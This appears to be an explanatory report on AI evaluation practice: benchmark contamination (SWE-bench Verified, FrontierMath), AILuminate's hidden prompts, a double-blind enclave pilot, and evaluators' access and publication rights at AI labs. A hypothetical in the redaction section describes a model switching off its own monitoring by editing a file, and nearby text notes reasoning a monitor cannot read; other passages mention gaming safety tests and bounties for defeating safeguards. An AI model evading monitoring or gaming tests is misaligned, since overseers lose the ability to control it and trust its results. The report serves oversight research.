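SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a fix, which is then checked automatically. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said the set had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report the findings.

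Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% (about 82) had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. The percentage is probably lower for the other 362 problems, because OpenAI examined the ones most likely to have faults.

The faulty checks are a separate problem from contamination, and they would have been just as faulty if they had been kept secret. They can lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, whereas contamination can raise the score of a model that has memorised the answers. With 82 faulty problems, a model that fixed every bug correctly could score as low as 84%.

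Memorisation and faulty checks can also combine. If a check accepts only a repair that closely matches the original programmer's, a model that remembers the original will pass, while one that finds an equally good but different repair will fail. Secrecy would have prevented the memorisation, but far fewer people could then have noticed the faulty checks.

### Other evidence of contamination

A simple way to check for contamination is to compare a model's results on old and new questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a trial by the engineer Horace He, who tested GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021, which were probably in its training data, and none of the ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the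 chance that all ten successes would be on the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from ten to zero.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) mentions two larger studies. Xu and colleagues analysed 31 models and reported "substantial instances" of misused test data in mathematics. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores rise with both contamination and model size.

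Most of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a model can memorise an answer. A safety test usually measures whether the model will refuse a harmful request, so there is no answer to memorise. Contamination can still distort the score, because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact requests in the test without making it refuse the same requests in other words.

### MLCommons' proposal for a six-month delay

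MLCommons, a consortium that builds tests for the AI industry, considered a fixed delay for its safety test in 2024. It had just released an early version with all 43,090 of its prompts, the requests that testers send to a model. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, warned that later versions would probably not be fully open. They listed four options:

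- withhold a random part of the prompts
- withhold certain types of prompt
- delay the release of the prompts for a set period, such as six months
- retire the set if its integrity came into doubt

Unlike a software tool, a test can stop being valid once it is published, even after a delay. Suppose MLCommons had started using a set of prompts in January and published it in July. Outsiders could have checked the grades from the first half of the year. But any model trained on data from after July might have seen the prompts, so MLCommons would have needed a new set the day it published the old one. Replacing the prompts every six months, at the size of its current official test, would require 24,000 new prompts a year in each language.

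The early version also required companies that published their scores to promise not to train on the prompts, and to retract a score if the prompts turned up in their training data. MLCommons could permanently ban a system for breaking the rules, even by accident. These rules depend on developers knowing what is in their own training data, and MLCommons has since acknowledged that even companies with policies against training on tests find this difficult.

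### AILuminate's practice and official tests

MLCommons released the finished test, AILuminate, in December 2024. Its suppliers wrote two separate sets of 12,000 prompts per language, covering 12 kinds of hazard. Instead of adopting the six-month delay, MLCommons made one set available for practice and kept the other hidden. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four ways to use the two sets.

| Test | Prompts | Terms for the prompts | Who marks the replies | Can users publish results? |
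|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | CC-BY 4.0 (free to reuse with credit) | An open model, such as Meta's Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own licence | An open model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own licence | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

The same page describes the demo as a sample of the official test, which would mean that MLCommons had published a tenth of its secret prompts. That description is probably a mistake, because MLCommons said when it announced the demo that the prompts came from the practice set.

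The evaluator is a group of AI models that check whether each reply breaks the safety rules. MLCommons then compares the system with a reference, based on the safest small open models it has tested. If the reference gave 240 bad replies to the 12,000 official prompts, a system with fewer than 120 would earn "Very Good" and one with between 120 and 360 would earn "Good". A system needs fewer than 12 bad replies to earn "Excellent", regardless of the reference's results.

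MLCommons balanced its practice and hidden sets so that a system should score about the same on both, which lets it catch some contamination. If a chatbot gives 60 bad replies on the practice set and 240 on the hidden one, its developer has probably trained it on the practice prompts, deliberately or not. Comparing the scores can't detect contamination if the developer has obtained both sets.

This secrecy also makes things harder for the developer. After an official test, it gets a grade report but no list of the prompts its system failed, according to the MLCommons FAQ. A company with a poor grade for self-harm knows it has a problem but has to use the practice prompts to work out what it is. If the evaluator has misjudged the system's replies, the company can complain but can't point to the mistake.

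### Members, sponsors and the trademark

AILuminate is an example of research that companies fund together. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes MLCommons as a consortium backed by several dozen technology firms. The firms also contribute staff. Employees of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm helped create AILuminate, and employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft, which make models that the test might grade, co-wrote the 2024 paper.

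MLCommons does not share its evaluator's training data with anyone, including members. But when it launched AILuminate, it offered sponsors the option of including their systems in the public results. Sponsorship doesn't improve a system's grade, though a sponsor that expected a bad one could presumably stay out. MLCommons responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by citing its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of several outside suppliers for the prompts. It also says there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat, which is hard to accept when companies use high scores to attract customers.

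MLCommons uses its trademark to control what companies claim about their results. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to advertise only an official grade that MLCommons has published. The company must state the test's language and version and the date it looked up the result. It may compare the grade only with others from the same version and language, and never with a score from another organization's test. Without such rules, a company could train on the practice prompts and then advertise its practice score.

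The guidelines also restrict critics, because they prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results, even from the demo prompts. A researcher who ran those 1,200 prompts on a popular chatbot and found many more failures than its official grade suggested would break the guidelines by announcing this under the AILuminate name. The CC-BY licence allows almost any reuse of the prompts, so the researcher could perhaps publish without the name, but readers would then struggle to connect the finding to the grade. MLCommons could fix this by letting people publish demo results clearly labelled "unofficial", a label it already requires inside companies.

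### Replacing stale prompts

Even a hidden test wears out. In April 2026 MLCommons announced a system for replacing AILuminate's prompts, citing BenchRisk, a method for judging the quality of tests. BenchRisk rates how long a test is likely to stay useful, and the median score for 26 AI tests was only 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75. (The announcement was partly an advertisement for AILuminate, and a low score can come from models getting better as well as from leaks.)

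MLCommons will replace prompts when measurements show that they have stopped working, instead of on a calendar. It plans to use item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use for school and medical tests. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a system passes a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is how safe the system is, b is how difficult the prompt is, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Take a prompt with b = 0, an unsafe system with θ = −1 and a safe one with θ = 1. If a = 2, the unsafe system passes 12% of the time and the safe one 88%, so the prompt is useful. If a falls to 0.2, the figures are 45% and 55%, and the prompt reveals very little about either system.

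When MLCommons retires a prompt, it can replace it with one from a reserve never used for testing. It then checks whether all 12 hazards still have enough prompts at different levels of difficulty, and orders new ones to fill any gaps. People will review prompts that are hard for the evaluator to judge. MLCommons was still building the first parts of the system in 2026.

Two of its plans could make the prompts harder to keep secret. First, it wants many more people to write them, including employees of its members and members of the public who pass a qualification process, and every writer will know at least their own prompts. Second, it makes agreements with AI companies so that their abuse filters don't block thousands of harmful-looking requests, and a company that has agreed to this can presumably recognise the test.

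MLCommons insists that prompts in use stay private, but its announcement leaves open whether retired ones will become public. There is a good case for publishing them, because a retired prompt has little value left as a test, and outsiders could use it to check old grades and look for faults in how MLCommons writes prompts. Releasing prompts when they are retired also suits a test better than releasing them on a set date. The main danger is that retired prompts may closely resemble current ones, so a developer could train on them and do better on the live test without making its model much safer. MLCommons could check for this by publishing a small batch first and seeing whether scores on the live prompts jump.

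### Private questions and public design

Truong and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford University, propose that testers keep a test's content secret and keep changing it, but publish the whole design. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for marking replies and the formula for the final score. The design is the account of what the test is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does so.

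Their argument for hiding the content relies on other researchers' economic theory and adds no new proof or experiment. They treat testing as a game in which the tester first chooses a scoring rule and the developer then changes its model, at some cost, to raise its score. Suppose a developer has £100,000 to spend. Spending it on better safety training would raise the score by 5 points, while spending it on training on the test's questions would raise the score by 30 points without making the model any safer. A developer that cares only about its score will train on the questions if it can get them, and otherwise will have to pay for the safety training.

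The theory also suggests that testers should be somewhat unpredictable. Ederer and colleagues, whose 2018 model Truong's team reviews, found that testers can benefit from hiding how much each part of a score counts, because the people being tested then have to work on every part. The result assumes that those people dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the tester does.

All this assumes that the developer wants to game the test. If it would instead use the questions to find and fix weaknesses, hiding the questions makes its AI less safe than it could have been. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on this assumption, and they cite one model in which secrecy makes the scoring less accurate. A small company that has never had a safety team is more likely to learn from a list of failures than to exploit it, so the best policy may differ between developers.

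They also keep the marking rule secret, which is harder to defend. MLCommons cites research by Messing (2026) showing that disagreement among evaluators over individual items accounts for 44% to 61% of the variation in safety measurements. If so, a tester that hides its evaluator is hiding the largest source of error. Publishing the evaluator would let developers train models to score well on it, but the tester could instead let researchers submit their own sample replies and compare the evaluator's verdicts with those of human experts.

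Keeping questions secret also doesn't make a test's owner neutral. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released FACTS, a test of factual accuracy with public and hidden parts. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that Kaggle, which Google also owns, runs the evaluations, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first. The result may well be correct, but outsiders can't rule out that Google's developers knew more about the hidden part than other developers did.

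Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies, also runs private tests. Truong and colleagues worry that the tasks in Scale's tests may resemble those in the data its customers buy. In October 2026 the company published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with a US government centre. A Scale official told FedScoop that it was important to use questions no model had seen (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Using unseen questions protects the test from leaks, but they could still resemble the training data Scale sells.

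A developer can also mislead people about a test without seeing any of its questions. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies, and reportedly published only the strongest version's score. If all 27 versions were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above the average. Preventing this requires a rule that developers register each attempt and publish every result.

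### The double-blind pilot

An evaluator that tests a closed model through the developer's online service risks having its prompts recorded. It could avoid this by running the model itself, but developers almost never hand over the weights. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a trial in which neither the evaluator nor the developer had to give its material to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) is Google DeepMind's account of the trial.

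The trial used an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied a program called PySyft to manage the process. It went roughly as follows:

1. Google and the evaluator each submitted the code they wanted to run.
2. Both sides approved the code and agreed who would receive the results.
3. The computer produced an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code it had loaded.
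4. The model's weights and the evaluator's prompts entered the enclave in encrypted form.
5. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave, and the evaluator received the replies.

Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in this way, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an institute that studies how to audit AI companies, used unreleased AILuminate prompts from MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

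| Party | What it brought | What it couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights | The prompts and the model's replies |
| AVERI | Prompts from MLCommons' reserve | The weights |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own private prompts | The weights |

Approving the code was difficult because each side's code can contain trade secrets too. Google might not want to show how it runs its models, but an evaluator can't safely approve a hidden program that might copy the test prompts. The designers let each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data out, so the evaluator can approve the hidden code without knowing how it works.

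*Double Blind Evals* (2026), the partners' technical report, concludes that the method gives "cryptographic guarantees" of confidentiality, but the pilot fell somewhat short of that. According to MINT Research's summary of the report, adapting Gemini to run entirely on open components would have taken too much work, so the pilot still used some Google code that nobody else could inspect or check against the list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, though they had better protection than a promise not to keep records.

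The partners haven't published a price. Their report puts the extra computing at under 5%, based on earlier measurements of the Nvidia chip they used, and says most of the burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. AVERI took no payment for its work. Later trials should cost less if the parties can reuse the contracts, but a bigger model would need many connected chips, while this one fitted on one. The term "frontier-class" somewhat overstates Flash-Lite, which was the cheapest model in a family more than a year old.

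OpenMined had already tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using GPT-2 and public questions so that neither side risked exposing a secret. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposed a similar system that would also let users check that they are talking to a model that complies with the rules. That would address another weakness of secret testing, which is that a developer could submit a safer version of its model and sell a different one.

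If enclaves become routine, test owners could reuse hidden prompts for much longer, because testing a model would no longer expose the prompts to its developer. Outsiders would then go even longer without seeing the prompts, so any faults in them would last longer.

The pilot did not show whether the prompts were good. An enclave would have run the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified as accurately as the sound ones. MLCommons itself cautions that its experts invented the prompts, that results vary considerably, and that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how Gemini scored.

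An outside reviewer could measure those faults without publishing the prompts. Suppose MLCommons let a reviewer read 200 randomly chosen hidden prompts, along with the evaluator's verdicts on some replies. If the reviewer found mistakes in 10 of the 200 cases, the error rate for the whole test would probably be between 2% and 8%. MLCommons could publish that estimate beside every grade, and it would have to replace at most 200 of its 12,000 prompts if it stopped trusting the reviewer to keep them secret.

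## Whether funders can control access without controlling findings

Secret test questions attract more suspicion when the company that paid for them also makes one of the models being tested. OpenAI did both with FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems so hard that a specialist may need several days to solve one. FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, but people use tests like it to judge how fast AI is advancing. The terms of the arrangement are unusually well documented because Epoch AI, the nonprofit that built the test, had to explain them after a public dispute.

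### How OpenAI's role became public

Epoch approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. The investor Nat Friedman had already paid for a pilot. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch presented the test in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's connection with the test became public the same day, and that Epoch acknowledged it in a footnote to an updated version of its paper.

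Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly assumed that only Epoch would use their work. Critics raised this in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open about it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the main terms of the arrangement with OpenAI.

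Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the funder. It asked before the November launch but received permission only as the o3 announcement approached, so the funder's identity was also restricted until OpenAI agreed to its release. But the contract did let Epoch tell contributors that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was partly to blame for their surprise.

### What OpenAI and Epoch each controlled

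| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the 300 problems |
| Problem statements | OpenAI receives all of them; Epoch needs its written permission to share them with anyone else |
| Solutions | OpenAI receives them, except for a holdout set of 50 problems |
| Scores | Epoch may test any model and publish the result |
| Funder's name | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it |
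| Training | OpenAI promised verbally not to train models on the material |

OpenAI couldn't stop Epoch from publishing a bad score for o3, which is probably the most important protection for readers. But OpenAI could run the problems on its own models whenever it liked, so it could pick whichever version scored best, much as Meta reportedly did with Llama 4. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't clearly rule this out.

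None of this shows that OpenAI inflated o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the company had reported it accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test. A written promise about training would have given Epoch something to enforce in court, but it wouldn't have let Epoch see what was in o3's training data.

### The 50-problem holdout set

Epoch created the holdout set to test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. It was still finishing the set in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3's score.

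The holdout set can reveal contamination, as AILuminate's hidden prompts do. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Without unfair help, it should do about as well on the other 50, but with so few problems, a gap of up to 13 points could easily be luck. A holdout score of 15% would therefore prove very little, but 5% would be strong evidence of contamination.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the holdout an illusion because OpenAI would still receive the problem statements. If Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, so could OpenAI. At three days per problem and $1,000 a day, all 50 solutions would cost $150,000, a small sum for a company of its size. Romer also objected that no rival would see the questions in advance, and compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam paper early.

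He is right that withholding the solutions only makes cheating harder. Withholding the problem statements too would have been better, although Epoch would still have had to send them to OpenAI's servers to test a model there. An enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's trial could keep OpenAI from seeing them during testing.

Romer was also too pessimistic in predicting that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch later published its own results for OpenAI's models, and they differed from the company's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing or a different selection of problems (180 from an early version, against Epoch's 290). Two organisations can therefore get different scores on the same test without either of them cheating.

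OpenAI's privileged access also makes Epoch's routine decisions look suspicious. In January 2026 Epoch fixed two faulty problems in its hardest tier, a set of 50 problems added later, and adjusted several scores. All the models it credited with solving the two problems were OpenAI's. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had the best mathematical models at the time. Epoch announced the change openly, but outsiders can't check a correction to a private problem.

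In June, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI could have spotted some of these errors earlier by comparing its models' answers with Epoch's solutions, but its competitors could not make that comparison.

### What Epoch changed in later work

In June 2025 Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. He acknowledged in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had told contributors about the funding only if they asked. He promised that Epoch would own its future tests, offer AI companies equal access to them, and name the funders of each test when releasing it.

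The next month, Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath. Epoch discloses that xAI paid for the work and supplied computing credits, but says it signed no confidentiality agreement and was free to publish any result. It reported that Grok 4 solved 2% of the hardest tier, though technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. This is good evidence that a company can pay for a test without controlling the result, although a disappointed client can decline to hire the same tester again.

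In July 2026 Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it owns outright. Nobody has solved these problems, so no funder can obtain the answers in advance. Anyone may buy access from Epoch to the programs that check proposed solutions, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Offering access on equal terms may therefore still leave only one company with it, if no other is willing to pay.

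Epoch went further in September with a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It published the problems and all the code, so no developer has privileged access to the questions. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 within the fixed budget of $300 per problem. The model solved three more in extra attempts, many with larger budgets, but Epoch left those out of the official score. A public scoring rule like this protects a result from a funder's influence, because readers can see when the tester breaks it.

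These changes apply only to new work, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original FrontierMath. In 2026 it also paid Epoch for an audit of FrontierMath's data, according to the list of donors and clients in Epoch AI's *Funders*. The list gives amounts for most donations, including about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, but not for work that companies commission. Readers can therefore tell that OpenAI is a client but not how much Epoch would lose if it left. (Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a small stake in the industry it measures.)

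### How much access evaluators need

Epoch can test a publicly available model without asking its developer. An evaluator examining a model before release needs the developer's cooperation, so the developer has leverage even if it pays nothing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

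| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information from the developer | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read the answers and reasoning, use versions without safety training or filters | Standing instructions to the model, topics left out of training, how the safeguards work | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model on the evaluator's own data and see how likely it was to choose each word | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | Large jumps in ability |
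| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Models whose release depends on the results |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With AL2 access, the evaluator can calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular dangerous answer, even if that answer never appears during the test. An evaluator who can train the model may also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

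A company that grants only AL1 access might therefore receive a favourable report from an honest evaluator who is free to publish everything, so access and findings cannot be completely separate. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 safely, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Developers do have real reasons for caution. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence institute RUSI, identify seven categories of security risk:

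- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer trained it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

One of the report's examples is LLaMA, a model that Meta sent to approved researchers in 2023 and that soon appeared in full on a public file-sharing network. Other examples come from ordinary business software, and the report concedes that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the work, but the report still rejects blanket restrictions. It also warns that black-box access isn't automatically safe, since somebody can train a copy on a model's answers.

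These risks are good reasons to protect an evaluator's computer, limit what the evaluator can download and close the account on time. Most of them have little to do with the conclusions in the evaluator's report, since reading that a model failed a safety test doesn't enable anyone to steal it.

Hurel and colleagues at RUSI borrowed the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues but moved a model's raw reasoning and standing instructions from AL1 to AL2. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore disagree with its evaluator about what that included, so the contract should list each item.

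### Who decides what evaluators publish

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how leading developers treated outside evaluators of particular models. Much of its information came from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Evaluators | Terms for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | After company review and possible redaction |
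| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio | Needs approval for pre-release work, but not for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Google's staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | No approval needed after release |

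The institute found no mention of outside evaluators for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Google pays its evaluators and lets them choose their methods, but its own experts review the raw results, decide how serious the harms are and write them up. If an evaluator thought a model's advice on a cyberattack was alarming and Google rated it moderate, the public would see only Google's rating. Google may be right, since its staff know the model well, but readers wouldn't know that the evaluator disagreed, and they couldn't ask because they don't know who the evaluator is.

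OpenAI controls publication more tightly before a model's release, when a finding could still change the decision to release it, than afterward. It has allowed METR to publish a full report on GPT-5. OpenAI has the final say over what its system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks, includes from an evaluator's report. It shows evaluators its summaries so they can check the facts.

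Sometimes a developer can give an evaluator useful information without handing over documents. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 didn't contradict the company's internal results. METR had to take OpenAI's word, but the statement was specific enough to embarrass the company if it later proved false.

### Early-access programmes and bounties

Individual researchers often have less bargaining power than an organisation such as METR. In December 2024, OpenAI invited them to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next models. They could build new tests or controlled demonstrations of serious harm that widely used models couldn't yet cause. OpenAI didn't mention pay or the right to publish in its announcement. A company might withhold a demonstration of serious harm for good or bad reasons, so an applicant would want to settle the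 right to publish before starting work.

In a bug bounty, a company offers a reward for finding a particular kind of flaw. Suppose a developer offers $20,000 for a prompt that defeats its safeguards against helping to make biological weapons, and every participant must sign a confidentiality agreement. Keeping the prompt secret makes sense, but if the agreement covers everything participants learn, 40 people could break the safeguards in a weekend and none of them could reveal it. The developer could avoid this by keeping the prompts confidential but publishing the number of participants, the number who succeeded and the date it fixed the flaw.

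Confidentiality agreements can also discourage evaluators from taking part. In 2025 Epoch AI was considering whether to test models before release, but worried that such agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators and give them access similar to its employees'. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

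Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see much of this information in private and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic was the first to start this arrangement, with METR. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

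In difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
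|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and any redactions must be narrowly defined. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This gives METR a much stronger position than the usual right to publish "after review", because Anthropic has to consider how a redaction will look if METR objects to it.

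It is somewhat unclear what METR can see. NDTV reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes customer data, privileged information and some architectural details as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because an evaluator can protest the company's omission of a fact from its report only if it knows that fact.

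SecureBio is in a weaker position. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and stronger publication rights. Even if nobody at Anthropic intends to reward a gentle review, SecureBio has a reason to avoid a harsh one. Anthropic could remove that reason by deciding on further access and rights before it reads the review.

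A strong right to publish also doesn't ensure that anyone has time to find the problems. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. He expects METR to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. METR has promised to describe the limits of its work, so readers should at least learn which parts of the company it never examined.

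On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. As Mowshowitz acknowledges, this was only a first phase, and OpenAI may still expand it.

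### Telling redaction from suppression

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model switched off its own monitoring in 14 of 100 trials by editing a certain file, and that the company had known about the problem for two months. The company could fairly remove the file's name, since an attacker might use it. Removing the number of trials or how long the company had known would protect only the company's reputation.

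Trade secrets are harder to separate from findings. If a new model does part of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, competitors would like to know that about its architecture. The same fact matters for safety, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss part of it. NDTV's sources identified this sort of overlap as a main obstacle in the negotiations. One compromise is to report that the monitor can't read some of the reasoning but leave out why.

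Companies also want to correct mistakes before a report appears. They can send comments to the evaluator, and publish a reply if the evaluator disagrees, without needing the power to edit the report.

Outsiders usually can't see what a company removed, but other evidence can help:

- The contract listed the permitted grounds for redaction before the work began.
- The report marks each cut and gives the ground for it.
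- The evaluator confirms that its conclusions are unchanged, or says that they aren't.
- The evaluator posted a hash of the original report before the company reviewed it.

Comparing many reports would also help. If a company removes architectural details from critical reports but leaves them in flattering ones, secrecy probably isn't its real concern. But a simple count of redactions could be misleading, because a report of a successful attack contains more dangerous detail than a report of a failed one, so even an honest company would cut more from critical reports.

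Sometimes a company withholds an entire report. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing. If the company hires one evaluator and has to publish the report, there is a 30% chance that the public will be falsely reassured. If it hires five independent evaluators and can choose which reports to publish, there is an 83% chance that it will have at least one report that misses the ability, and that report could be honest and unredacted. Outsiders could detect the missing reports if the company registered every evaluation in advance.

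### Which safeguards would help

Disclosing the funder is the easiest safeguard to adopt. If Epoch had named OpenAI from the start, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers would have treated o3's score more carefully. But disclosure wouldn't have given other developers access to the problems, and it does little to help an evaluator who needs permission to publish. It works best when the funder also reveals how much it paid and what it received in return.

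Pooled funding, as in the Alignment Project, would have given OpenAI a weaker claim to own FrontierMath. Pooling is less useful for tests of unreleased models, because an evaluator needs access from the one company that owns the model, however many donors fund the work.

The most direct protection against suppression is a right to publish, agreed before the work begins. Epoch had one for its scores, and METR has a version of it at Anthropic. Evaluators also need a deadline for the company's review, like those in university contracts, especially when the company is about to release a model. The right to publish should also outlast the contract. Otherwise, a company could end both the evaluator's access and its ability to publish by ending the contract.

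METR's right to challenge redactions in public still leaves readers with two conflicting accounts of a passage they can't read. An independent judge could settle the dispute by reading the passage in confidence and ruling within, say, ten working days on whether it fell under one of the agreed grounds for redaction. If the company lost, the passage would go back in. If the judge missed the deadline, the report could appear with the passage still redacted and a note that a ruling was pending, so that the delay wouldn't hold up the rest.

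Qualified outsiders are scarce, as they are for reviews of other secret work, but the company and the evaluator could jointly choose a judge before the work begins and split the fee equally. This would cost little compared with placing six people inside the company. The judge might have very little to do, since a company is less likely to demand a poorly justified redaction if it expects the judge to overrule it.

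## What delay costs when AI changes quickly

A ten-day wait for a judge's ruling would hardly affect the value of an evaluator's report, but a restricted period of six months might. If a team finished a study of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in May 2026 and its funder held the paper until November, the paper might still be correct, but it would describe a model that OpenAI had since replaced. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro about 159 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The difference is nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Progress can even overtake research before it starts, which is why ARIA cancelled its £18 million grant.

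### A simple model of the loss

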